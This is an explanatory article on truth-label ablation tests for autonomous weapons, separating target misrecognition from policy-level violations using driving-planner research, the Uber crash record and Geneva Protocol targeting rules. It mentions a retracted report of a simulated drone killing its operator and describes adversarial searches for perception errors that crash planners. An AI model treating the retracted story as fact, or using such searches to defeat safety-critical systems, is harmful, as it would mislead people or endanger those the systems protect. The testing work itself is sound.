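# Perfect-perception tests of autonomous weapons: separating rule violations from target misrecognition

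## What the test does and which question it answers

A perfect-perception ablation is a simulation test of an autonomous weapon, meaning a weapon that can select and attack targets without a further decision by a human operator. In machine learning, an ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to learn what that part contributes. In this test, engineers replace the weapon's target-recognition output with the simulator's true labels, leave the rest of the system unchanged, and check whether the weapon still attacks people or objects that the rules forbid it to attack. The result helps to show whether such attacks come from mistaken identity or from how the system decides.

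Suppose a simulated drone has orders to destroy military trucks on a stretch of road, and it fires on an ambulance there. The run contains a violation because the ambulance is a protected target, a person or object that the rules under test forbid attacking. The drone's classifier, the software that assigns each object a type, may have labelled the ambulance a military truck, so the drone carried out its orders on the wrong object. This is misrecognition. Alternatively, the classifier may have labelled the ambulance correctly and passed that label to the software that decides on attacks, and the drone fired anyway. This is a policy-level violation, an attack on a protected target that results from how the system decides rather than from a wrong label. An observer who sees only the strike cannot tell which happened. Saying that the drone "recognised" the ambulance means only that the correct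 label was available when it fired.

### The processing chain and the point of substitution

Several processing steps lie between the ambulance on the road and the release of a weapon. Sensors such as cameras and radar turn light or radio echoes into data. Detection picks out the parts of the data that contain an object. Classification gives each object a label, usually with a confidence score. Tracking links detections from successive moments into one moving object with a position, heading and speed. The policy turns these labelled objects and the mission orders into actions, including the decision to engage. Flight control and weapon release then carry out the decision. The order varies between real designs, and some detect and classify in one step.

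The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the same chain as an observe-orient-decide-act loop. "Observe" covers sensing and signal processing, "orient" covers automatic target recognition, "decide" covers choosing a course of action, and "act" covers engaging the target. The guidebook recommends testing at every stage, because noise, delay or failure in one component can spread to the others and get worse, and an integrated system can fail even when each component appears to work.

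The ablation cuts this chain between recognition and policy. Because a simulator places every object in the scene, it has a record of each object's true type, which testers can pass to the policy instead of the classifier's output. These substituted types are called truth labels, and the place where they enter is the cut point. Testers run the scenario once with the drone's own classifier (the own-perception run) and once with the truth labels (the truth-label run). In the second run, the policy receives "ambulance" even if the camera image is poor. If the drone strikes the ambulance in both runs, the strike is a persisting violation.

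### Why the two failures need different repairs

Developers can reduce misrecognition by adding training images of ambulances in dust or at dusk, fitting a better sensor, or requiring a higher confidence score before an attack. These measures don't fix a policy-level violation. If the policy fires on objects already labeled "ambulance", a better classifier only makes that label more reliable, and could even increase the number of strikes if the policy treats ambulances as worthwhile targets. Fixing the violation requires changing the mission orders, the reward used to train the policy, or the rules that block an engagement.

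A wrong diagnosis therefore wastes time and may leave the fault in place. Developers cannot identify what to fix if they do not know why a system failed, as Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) point out in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government. They see little guarantee that adding training data, the obvious response, will solve the problem, and it may disturb behaviour that had been stable. The Department of Defense likewise lists slower and more expensive fixes among the consequences of tracing a deficiency to the wrong stage.

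A team that correctly traces its drone's ambulance strikes to misrecognition still has to find out whether the problem can be fixed and what the fix would sacrifice. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, an earlier IDA paper (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, P-9116, 2018), illustrates this with a Doppler radar, which finds targets by their motion. If the radar misses fast-moving targets, the implementation is faulty, and engineers can repair it without giving anything up. With slow-moving targets, wind can cause false alarms, and raising the detection threshold to suppress them also makes the radar miss real targets. A stationary target may be indistinguishable from its background, in which case there may be no design within the given size, weight and power limits that can detect it. Similarly, if the drone's sensor cannot distinguish ambulances from trucks at the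 range of attack, the remaining remedy is to restrict where and how the drone operates.

### Flawed perception, poor reasoning and bad choice

Sparrow and colleagues divide machine decision-making into perceiving, reasoning and selecting a course of action. They argue that when a machine responds wrongly, testers cannot know in advance which of these steps went wrong, or whether a sensor failed, so they need to see inside the system.

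A drone with flawed perception records the ambulance as a truck. Poor reasoning starts from a correct label but draws a false conclusion, for instance that this ambulance is carrying ammunition and has lost its protection. Sparrow and colleagues call a choice bad when it conflicts with mission goals and priorities even though the system's current understanding of the world is complete and correct. A drone makes a bad choice in this sense if it records the vehicle as "ambulance, carrying patients, protected" and still fires on it.

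Truth labels remove only perceptual errors about what an object is. A violation that persists may come from poor reasoning or a bad choice, since both occur inside the policy. To tell which, testers have to compare the conclusions the system reached before it fired with those it should have reached, which requires a record of its internal states. Sparrow and colleagues warn that this is difficult because a machine's world model (the store of information it uses to make decisions) may look nothing like a human description of the same scene.

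Their definition also judges a choice against the mission's goals, so it can miss violations by a weapon. If a drone's mission score counts every destroyed vehicle and has no term for ambulances, firing on an ambulance is consistent with those goals, and the definition does not classify it as a bad choice. A test for violations needs a prohibition written separately from the mission score.

Sparrow and colleagues also distinguish an incorrect world model from an incomplete one, which affects how testers interpret a violation that persists under perfect perception. An incorrect model contradicts the facts, while an incomplete model may agree with them throughout and still lack something that a good decision requires. Consider a drone whose software has the categories "vehicle" and "person" but no category for medical transport. The truth label for the ambulance is then "vehicle", and the drone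 may well attack in both runs. A more accurate classifier would not help, yet the policy never received the information it needed to hold fire. Sparrow and colleagues treat the whole division as illustrative, since some AI designs have no clear boundary between perception, reasoning and selection.

### One crash that fitted several causes

On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. Sparrow and colleagues, writing that June while the investigation was still open, used the crash to show that several different faults could explain the same outcome. Early reports suggested that the car had detected the pedestrian but had not taken evasive action. The software might have made a perception error, either by identifying her as something harmless, such as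 a plastic bag, or by misjudging her position relative to the roadway. It might have made a reasoning error by calculating that she would be clear of the lane in time. Or it might have identified the hazard correctly and left the response to the human driver, because its designers had accepted that arrangement to reduce false alarms. Sparrow and colleagues called these possibilities speculative and said that the only way to distinguish among them was to examine the vehicle's world model before, during and after the crash.

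The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained those records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed in the last seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
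| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

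The software never labelled her a pedestrian, so perception failed. The NTSB also found faults in how the software predicted movement and responded to emergencies. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and restarted its prediction, so it repeatedly treated a walking woman as stationary. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it withheld braking for one second, as designed, to guard against false alarms. At both the start and the end of that second, preventing the collision required harder braking than the software's limit allowed. The design did not allow maximum braking just to soften an impact, so the software sounded an alert and initiated a plan to slow gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

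In Sparrow and colleagues' terms, the record contains flawed perception, poor reasoning about the pedestrian's path and a questionable rule for selecting an action. The NTSB did not use these categories. It named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) instead attributes the crash to decision-making that could not tolerate realistic perception errors. On that reading, the fault lies in how perception and decision-making fitted together, and a test of either one alone could miss it.

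Uber later made separate changes to path prediction and braking. Engineers changed the prediction software to include crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians and to keep an object's past positions when its label changed. They also removed the one-second braking delay and allowed emergency braking even where it could only reduce the force of a collision. Uber then simulated the crash with a version of the software from September 2018. According to the NTSB, the new version labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted her path, and braked in time to prevent the collision. Because both labelling and prediction had changed, the simulation could not show which improvement was necessary.

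A truth-label run of the original software would have changed only the label it was given. Supplying "pedestrian" from the first detection onwards would have preserved the tracking history, since only a change of label erased it. The old software had no crossing goal to assign, but it could sometimes predict a mid-block crossing from observed speed, as long as it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It is unclear from the published record whether it would have done so early enough in Tempe. The purpose of the ablation is to answer this kind of question by experiment.

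### What a persisting violation proves

The simplest inference is that if violations persist under truth labels, misrecognition cannot be the whole cause. The truth-label run contains no wrong labels, so a strike on the ambulance in that run must have some other sufficient explanation. The classifier may also have failed in the own-perception run. For example, the drone may have labelled the ambulance a truck and fired in that run, then fired again in the truth-label run despite receiving the correct label.

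The converse inference is weaker. If the strike disappears under truth labels, the wrong label was necessary for it in that scenario, but the policy may still be at fault for attacking when the evidence for the label was weak. The inference also assumes that testers can replace the classifier without disturbing anything else, which may not be possible if developers trained perception and policy together.

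A truth-label run with no violations is also poor evidence that the weapon is safe to use. The Department of Defense warns that tests that give a component only ideal inputs overstate what a system can do, because they leave out the noise, delay and complexity of real hardware and surroundings. The truth-label run is informative when testers compare it with the own-perception run of the same scenario.

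### Whether anyone has run it on a weapon

No public report appears to describe a perfect-perception test of a fielded weapon. The most widely circulated story about a simulated drone attacking someone it should have spared is no substitute. In June 2023, news outlets around the world repeated an account of a US Air Force simulation in which an AI drone "killed" its own operator for standing in the way of its mission, but the account was retracted a day later (Wood, 2023).

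The closest published description is in *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scoring the ethical performance of autonomous systems, funded by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Its simulator has an optional module that replaces a system's image-based detection and tracking with perfect or deliberately degraded ground truth, "to ablate vision issues from reasoning performance". Diller and colleagues demonstrated the framework in 215 scenario configurations on a simulated quadrotor that searches an area for assets such as a mobile radar and reports them. The drone classified bystanders and adversaries well and usually accomplished its mission, but it scored poorly on refraining from marking targets near civilians, even in easy conditions. They conclude that it should not operate where bystanders are likely.

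Good recognition combined with poor restraint suggests a fault in the policy. The conditions for engagement that Diller and colleagues list also suggest this. They require a confident detection, sightings from several angles and a label that stays constant from frame to frame, but none concerns who is standing nearby. However, good classification scores across many runs do not establish that the drone had labelled the bystanders correctly in the runs where it marked a target beside them. Runs with the ground-truth module could test that, but Diller and colleagues report no results from such runs.

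Applying the method to a weapon requires combining work from several fields. Driving researchers replace a vehicle's perception inside a simulator and measure what its planner does. Military test guidance describes failure stage by stage and provides some of the engineering. Porter and colleagues, for example, describe stepping backwards through a modular system while varying its recorded data, and note that the instrumentation that records a system's internal signals could also inject them. In simulated targeting studies, experimenters tell the decision-maker what each target is. These studies provide the closest evidence on whether violations continue when the target's identity is known.

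## What driving research found when planners were given perfect perception

Self-driving researchers have run planners on true inputs for years. The planner in a driving system turns a description of the surrounding traffic into a path and a speed, so it corresponds to a weapon's policy. These inputs usually include an object's position and movement as well as its type, whereas truth labels supply only the type. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) ran a planner in CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving. The planner received the position, velocity, heading, size and type of each vehicle and pedestrian within 60 metres, updated 20 times a second.

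Researchers use true inputs to test a planner on its own, to train a second system that drives from sensors, and to measure how much perception errors matter.

### Testing the planner and weighing its errors

When several planners receive the same accurate inputs, perception cannot explain the differences in their scores. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners this way in nuPlan, a simulator that builds 15-second scenarios from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. On a scale from 0 to 100 that covers collisions, progress and comfort, three learned planners scored 44, 54 and 72. A car-following rule more than twenty years old scored 77. The paper's own planner, which simulates 15 candidate paths and picks the one that best satisfies a set of driving rules, scored 92.

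These scores come from closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what it meets next. The planners ranked very differently when their plans were compared with a fixed recording of human driving. The planner that best matched the recording received no information about other road users and scored only 54 in closed loop.

Closed-loop simulators can also produce crashes that only look like planning errors. In *AETHER* (2026), a study of a driving testbed, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision when the other vehicles followed their recorded paths. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault, because the recorded vehicles drove into a test car that had left its own recorded path. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 to 9 in 656 paired episodes, while those that were its fault did not change significantly.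 A weapons simulation with scripted civilians could have a similar weakness, since a scripted civilian may keep walking towards a second explosion when a real person would have fled after the first.

Researchers measure how much a perception error matters by comparing the planner's decision on the true scene with its decision on the misperceived one. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, treat the planner as choosing the action with the highest expected utility. They split any perception error into a planning-critical part, which changes how the actions compare, and a planning-invariant part, which does not.

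In their example, a car two metres wide drives down the middle of a road six metres wide. A traffic cone stands two to three metres left of centre, but the perception system places it within one metre of centre. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 to hitting the cone and 5 to braking hard. The car should continue, since the true scene carries no penalty for doing so, but it brakes because continuing in the mistaken scene carries a penalty of 10. An error that moved the cone all the way to the right-hand edge would be larger in metres but would not change either penalty. Similarly, mislabelling an ambulance as a school bus is harmless if the weapon's policy is to hold fire on both.

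Li and Yang also warn against judging an error by how much it changes the car's movement, because a slight swerve into a real cone is much worse than a wide detour around a cone that isn't there.

### Collisions that perfect inputs hid

In 2020, most simulation tests of planners assumed perfect perception or added simple random errors. In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction*, Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Uber's self-driving division, measured what those tests missed. They ran recorded laser-scanner data from 1,000 city scenes through PnPNet, a real perception and prediction model. They then passed its outputs to a planner and noted the scenes in which the planner's path led to a collision within the next three seconds.

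They then repeated the scenes with substitutes for PnPNet's outputs. One substitute was the true objects with their true future paths. Another added random errors to the true values. The most elaborate was a perception error model, a neural network trained to turn a true scene into the kind of flawed output that PnPNet would have produced. The results for a planner called PLT were as follows:

| Input to the planner | Share of real-perception collisions reproduced | Overlap between the two sets of collisions |
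|---|---|---|
| True objects and true future paths | 58.2% | 52.9% |
| True values with simple random errors | 92.7% | 34.5% |
| Outputs of the perception error model | 74.3% | 65.1% |

The overlap is the number of scenes with a collision in both runs, divided by the number with a collision in either. Together, the two percentages show how many collisions each substitute missed and how many it added. For every 100 collisions with real perception, perfect inputs reproduced 58, missed 42 and added about 10 that had not occurred with real perception. Those 10 correspond to new violations in a weapons test, which occur only in the truth-label run. Random errors missed only 7 collisions but added about 170, so crude noise is a poor substitute for a real classifier's mistakes.

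Wong and colleagues also tested a simpler planner that follows the car ahead. They report that it reproduced 32.4% of collisions with perfect inputs, and they list an overlap of 52.9%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because the overlap cannot exceed the share reproduced. On a separate validation set, the planner reproduced 53.3% of collisions with perfect inputs and 82.3% with the error model.

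Some collisions did not occur in tests with perfect inputs because the planner received information that the real system had missed or got wrong. On validation data, PnPNet detected 94% of vehicles but only 78% of pedestrians and 62% of cyclists. In one scene, it represented partly hidden pedestrians as a parked vehicle. In others, it predicted the wrong path for a road user and the planner steered into a collision, which it avoided when given the true path.

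The experiment has two limits as a model for a weapons test. Wong and colleagues checked three-second plans against recorded traffic and did not let the car drive in closed loop. They also replaced prediction along with perception, so the 42 collisions that disappeared include some caused by failures to forecast movement as well as some caused by failures to recognise objects. A test that replaces only the classifier's labels would leave the forecasting errors in place.

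### Infractions that remain with true inputs

The second use of true inputs is a training method called "learning by cheating". An expert program drives in the simulator with access to the true state of the scene, and a student model learns to copy the expert's actions from cameras and other sensors. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied why students trained this way still drive worse than their experts.

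The standard expert in CARLA is PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner. It computes a route along the lanes, adjusts it around fixed obstacles, forecasts collisions from the exact size and motion of every road user, and brakes when it finds one. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with the best version of their student, TransFuser v6, on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | PDM-Lite, true inputs | TransFuser v6, sensors |
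|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive: 220 routes of about 150 m, driving score | 97.0 | 95.2 |
| Bench2Drive, success rate | 92.3% | 86.8% |
| Longest6 v2: 36 routes of about 2 km, driving score | 73 | 62 |
| Town13: 20 routes of about 12.4 km, driving score | 36.3 | 3.52 |

The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction, such as a collision or running a red light. The success rate is the share of routes completed without an infraction.

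PDM-Lite committed infractions even though it had no perception errors. On Longest6 v2 it completed the routes in full, so infractions account for all 27 points it lost. Its Town13 score is lower partly because penalties multiply over a long route and partly because it completed only 83.4% of the distance.

The expert and the student differ in more than perception, so the gap between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of perception. The expert, PDM-Lite, follows hand-written rules and a detailed route, while the student, TransFuser v6, learned by imitation and receives only a few points along its route. The student had also never trained in Town13. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to imitation learning itself, because small errors compound and the model has not learned to recover from them.

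They also showed that part of the gap came from the demonstrations used to train the student. PDM-Lite reacts to road users that the student's cameras cannot see, and it drives with narrow safety margins because its inputs are exact. Nguyen and colleagues built a restricted expert that ignores objects outside the camera's view, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room when it turns across traffic. Training an earlier student on the restricted expert's driving raised its Longest6 v2 score from 22.5 to 34.1, with no change to its sensors or design. Although the restricted expert used less information than PDM-Lite, it matched PDM-Lite's score on Longest6 v2 and completed more Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, 96.6% against 92.3%.

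*PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to a clean comparison. It tested one learned planner on an earlier version of the Longest6 routes, first with true objects and then with an off-the-shelf perception module. The driving score fell from 81.4 to 57.7, but the module also had to estimate the route, so object recognition alone does not account for the drop. Two other planners scored only 38.0 and 45.1 with true inputs, well below the first planner's score with the perception module, so the quality of the planner mattered at least as much as the quality of perception.

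### Steering at the goal past visible hazards

Nguyen and colleagues also describe a failure that resembles a policy-level violation. Their student model receives a target point, which is a coordinate on the route to drive towards. When the target point lay in a neighbouring lane or inside an obstacle, the model steered aggressively towards it without avoiding obstacles or moving traffic.

These failures occurred in clear weather, on open roads and in light traffic, where perception errors were unlikely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked for the cause in how the model received its goal. The original design added the target point's coordinates in a small final module, after the model had processed the scene. The goal therefore interacted little with the scene information and could override it. With only a single target point, the model also could not tell a lane change from a direct approach.

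Nguyen and colleagues removed the final module and supplied the target point alongside the scene data. This raised the Longest6 v2 score from 34.1 to 40.7 and the Bench2Drive score from 84.9 to 87.3. Supplying the previous, current and next target points raised the scores further, to 42.1 and 89.3. However, the change made the model stray from its route more often, because it no longer snapped back towards the target point.

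The evidence that perception did not cause the failures is indirect, because Nguyen and colleagues inferred this from the easy conditions and did not rerun the failures with true inputs. Most of the gain from removing the final module also came from fixing a different fault, in which distant or oddly placed target points made the planned path incoherent. Even so, a weapon ordered to strike a coordinate could fail in a similar way if it gives the coordinate more weight than the label of whatever is there.

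### Changing one object at a time

True inputs also let researchers change a scene precisely. They can move a cone by changing two numbers in a list of objects instead of redrawing a camera image. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, used such changes to find out why a planner fails. Their planner, an updated version of Renz and colleagues' design, receives true objects from CARLA and learned by imitating PDM-Lite.

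PlanT 2.0 scored 74.7 on Longest6 v2, slightly above PDM-Lite. On Bench2Drive it scored 92.4, below the 95.2 that TransFuser v6 later reached using sensors, so a policy with perfect perception can score lower than a different policy that relies on sensors. On the long Town13 routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 on a distance-adjusted scale, compared with 61.6 for the expert.

Gerstenecker and colleagues then altered individual objects and watched the planned path. When they moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite one, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its way. When they left the warning sign in place and removed the cones behind it, the planner drove at the sign. It had learned a fixed response to cones, because CARLA's construction sites all look alike.

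In another test, they rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. Once the car had turned by about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner predicted normal driving speed in all four scenarios. PDM-Lite begins such a turn only when the road is clear, so the planner had learned to treat the car's angle as a sign of a clear road. Its training data also contained no crashes, and the planner often kept accelerating after a collision.

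The planner failed in these cases even though it had the correct class and position of the relevant objects. A policy can respond to the wrong feature of a correctly described scene, and changing one object can reveal which feature it uses. A weapons tester could similarly keep the label "ambulance" and change only the vehicle's speed or its distance from the ordered target. Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to PDM-Lite's driving style.

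The work on PlanT 2.0 also shows that "perfect" inputs can be incomplete or wrong. PlanT 2.0 received no information about roadside fences and repeatedly hit them when it made room for oncoming cars. The developers included only moving pedestrians in the input, because otherwise the car and a waiting pedestrian could each wait for the other to go. They also had to correct CARLA's records, which gave the wrong sizes for some static objects. Testers who give ground-truth labels to a weapon's policy therefore need to check which information reaches the policy and whether it is correct.

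### Tracing a crash to one module

If a planner steers into a car that the perception module never reported, its path looks reckless when compared with the true scene but may be sensible given what the planner received. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) avoids blaming a module for earlier modules' errors by judging each one against the outputs of the modules before it. The planner is at fault if its path crosses an object that perception and prediction had reported. The prediction module is at fault if its forecast departs from the object's true path, after a correction for any error in the position that perception supplied.

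Wang and colleagues used these rules to search for crashes in Pylot, an open-source driving system, running in CARLA. They attributed a crash to a module only if that module alone had erred in the half-second before it. Of 363 collisions that two older search methods found, 237 had no single module at fault by this standard.

Wang and colleagues then tested their diagnoses with an experiment very close to a perfect-perception ablation. They reran the scenario for each crash attributed to perception, replacing the perception output with true object boxes from the first error in that half-second onward. On average, this prevented 49.3 of 55.3 collisions, or 89.2%. They explain the rest by noting that correct inputs do not ensure safe decisions downstream. Some crashes may also have persisted because the correction came too late for the car to stop.

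The 89.2% covers only crashes that Wang and colleagues selected because perception alone had erred, so it doesn't measure the share of all crashes that better perception would prevent. Their figure of 100% for the planning module is even less informative. There is no single correct path to substitute for a bad one, so they replaced the planner's output with immediate braking, which prevented every collision. Forcing a weapon to hold fire would likewise prevent every violation, whatever its cause.

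They also found that most perception errors are harmless. When they randomly shifted or resized the reported object boxes by up to 10% in 100 normal scenarios, about 3% of the runs failed. With changes of up to 50%, about 19% failed.

### Plausible errors that break a planner

Random errors rarely cause a crash, but a deliberate search can find small errors that do. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) built a perception error model for this kind of search. Earlier models mostly disturbed each object separately, but theirs models errors across the whole scene and can produce duplicate detections and objects that do not exist. For any true scene, it generates many versions of what a particular detector might plausibly output. The search then looks through the likelier versions for one that makes the planner's path end in a collision.

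Hanselmann and colleagues applied the search to a learned planner on recorded street scenes. With the BEVFormer detector, the planner's path led to a collision in 3.2% of scenes. The rate was 3.4% with typical outputs of the error model and 6.2% with the outputs the search selected. The selected errors made the planner brake hard or accelerate in stationary traffic. In a check against a second detector, the selected errors were no larger than that detector's actual errors. The tests covered three-second plans, not continuous driving, so they do not show how often a car would have recovered.

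Giving the planner ground-truth labels would probably prevent these collisions, but its sensitivity to ordinary perception errors is part of the cause. A weapon's policy would have a similar weakness if it fired based on a label that changes from one moment to the next.

### What carries over to weapons

The comparison of PDM-Lite with its student shows why the ablation keeps the same policy in both runs. The true inputs must also be limited to what the weapon could have sensed. If the simulator gives the policy the label of an ambulance hidden behind a building, a violation may disappear because the policy received information about an extra object rather than because the classifier's mistake was corrected.

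The percentages themselves do not apply to weapons. A car must avoid hitting almost anything, so its planner depends mainly on where objects are and how they move, and less on what they are. Wang and colleagues could measure perception errors entirely by how well the reported boxes matched the true ones. A weapon's decision to fire depends much more on what the object is. Mistaking an ambulance for a truck of the same size might not change a car's path, but it can lead a weapon to fire on the ambulance and kill people.

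Failure is also far easier to define for a car than for a weapon. Wang and colleagues' software records a collision when the distance between two boxes reaches zero, and needs no information about anyone's status or intentions. A strike on a fighter may be lawful at one moment and unlawful seconds later, after the fighter has surrendered. CARLA stores the position and speed of every pedestrian, but a simulator records a surrender only if the test team writes one into the scenario.

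## Defining a violation and the true labels

Before the first run, the test team must define what counts as a violation and give every simulated object a true label. Both tasks draw on the law of armed conflict. Many of its targeting rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran have signed the treaty but not ratified it, although many of its protections also bind states as customary law. A military may add stricter rules, and testers can formalise those in the same way.

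### Turning a rule into a condition

A simulator can check a rule only if the rule specifies an object, the object's status, a moment and an action. The rule "Do not attack surrendering fighters" does not specify when a fighter has surrendered or which drone actions count as an attack.

Official definitions of autonomous weapons do not settle which moment of a simulated attack counts as the engagement, so testers have to decide. Lundgren and Wood (2026) compare several of these definitions in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The US definition rests on the ability to "select and engage targets", and a UN expert group uses similar wording.

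A drone selects a target when it designates an object for attack. Selection alone harms nobody, and Article 49 of the treaty defines attacks as acts of violence, so testers should log selections separately from violations. The log is useful because a drone that selects an ambulance and flies out of range before firing may have the same fault as one that fires. Releasing a weapon at a protected target is clearly an engagement. Failing to abort is clearly one too, since Article 57 requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection.

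A death does not prove that the drone engaged the person who died. Lundgren and Wood note that debris from a destroyed target can fall on inhabited areas. The violation condition covers what the drone aimed at, and harm to bystanders falls under the separate rule of proportionality.

Article 41 provides a rule that testers can write out in full. It forbids attacks on a person whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. For a person x and a time t, the condition is:

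```
VIOLATION(x, t) =
    PERSON(x)
    AND SURRENDERED(x, t)
    AND RECOGNISABLE(x, t)
    AND ( RELEASE(x, t) OR MISSED_ABORT(x, t) )

SURRENDERED(x, t) =
    x clearly signalled surrender at some time s, no later than t
    AND x committed no hostile act between s and t
    AND x did not try to escape between s and t
```

RELEASE is true if the drone releases a weapon at x at time t. MISSED_ABORT is true if a weapon is already on its way to x, t is the last moment when the drone could divert it, and the drone has not done so. RECOGNISABLE is true if the drone's sensors and messages have supplied enough evidence of the surrender by time t. The treaty gives no figure for "enough", so the team must set one, such as two seconds of unobstructed view of raised hands. A run contains a violation if the whole condition is true at any moment.

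Suppose the drone releases a guided missile at second 0. The missile will hit at second 12, and the drone can divert it until second 9. If the fighter drops his rifle and raises his hands at second 5, the surrender becomes recognisable at second 7. The release was lawful, but failing to divert the missile by second 9 is a violation. If he raises his hands at second 8, the drone has only one second of evidence by second 9, and the condition is false. The condition is also false if he surrenders at second 5 and picks the rifle up again at second 8.

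The team should apply the same evidence standard in both runs. In this example's truth-label run, the policy should receive the surrender label at second 7. Sending it at second 5 would give the policy information that no sensor could have provided by then.

### Why an object's class is not its legal status

A classifier assigns an object to a class, such as person, truck or hospital. The object's legal status determines whether an attacker may target it at a given moment. That status can change while the class stays the same, for example when a fighter surrenders.

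Article 41 also protects a fighter who is incapacitated by wounds or sickness and so cannot defend himself, again on condition that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A bandaged fighter who is still shooting therefore remains a lawful target, while an unconscious fighter is protected even if the camera shows no injury.

Under Article 51, civilians have protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A farmer who fires a mortar and later returns to his fields loses protection and then regains it, but the label "person" fits him throughout. A label such as "armed person" would not solve the problem, because the farmer may carry a rifle to guard his livestock, while an unarmed neighbour who radios target coordinates to an artillery crew is taking a direct part in hostilities.

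A hospital's legal status may depend on a warning that cameras cannot detect. Under Articles 12 and 13, a civilian hospital loses protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the warning must go unheeded. The presence of guards with light weapons or wounded soldiers does not remove the protection.

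"Dual-use" describes objects that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as a bridge that carries military convoys and commuters. The treaty gives them no separate status. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge that meets this test may therefore stop meeting it when the army changes its route.

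### Doubt and proportionality

Article 50 requires an attacker to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, and it names schools, houses and places of worship as examples. The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, as revised in 2023, also requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. When the doubt is about whether a known fighter is surrendering, Article 41 applies a separate test based on what the attacker should have recognised.

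None of these rules specifies how much doubt is enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply the presumption for persons only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information. A test team therefore has to choose a threshold and publish it with the results.

Truth labels can make the doubt rule impossible to test. The simulator stores each person as a civilian or a fighter, so a policy that receives those labels never faces doubt. Suppose a drone fires on a distant figure whom its sensors cannot identify, and the simulator lists the figure as a fighter. Testers who check only the true status will find no violation, although the drone had no adequate grounds to fire. To catch this, testers can define a violation as engaging a person when the information available to the drone does not establish that the person is a lawful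 target. The labels then need an "unresolved" value, and some runs need uncertain labels.

Proportionality depends on more than the target's status. Article 51 prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A correctly labelled military truck may be a lawful target on an empty road but an unlawful one beside a full school bus. The judgement depends on who is nearby, how far the weapon's effects reach, and what the commander expects to gain, none of which is included in the label "military truck".

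The choice of weapon alone can determine whether an attack is a violation. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike on a sports complex in Lamerd killed at least 22 people. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) reports that the mission found the attack disproportionate because the missile chosen scatters fragments over a wide area. The United States denies carrying out the strike. A simulation with perfect labels for the building and everyone in it would not reveal such a violation unless it also modelled the warhead.

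A team can instead give the drone a fixed limit that the simulator can easily check, such as holding fire whenever a civilian is within 50 metres of the target. Passing the check shows that the drone obeyed the limit, but lawyers still have to judge whether the limit satisfies the law for that weapon and mission.

### What each label should record

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, remarks for a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference, Conroy (2024) called for test scenarios that include the factors relevant to humanitarian law. A label scheme can include these factors by storing class and status separately, along with the time of each change and the evidence that reached the system. The table shows two possible records, one continuing the surrender example and the other for a hospital from which fighters begin firing at 14:00.

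| Field | Fighter | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Person | Hospital building |
| Status before | Lawful target | Protected |
| Status after | Protected under Article 41 | Protection lost under Article 13 |
| Time of change | Second 5 | 14:40, when the deadline in the warning passes and the firing continues |
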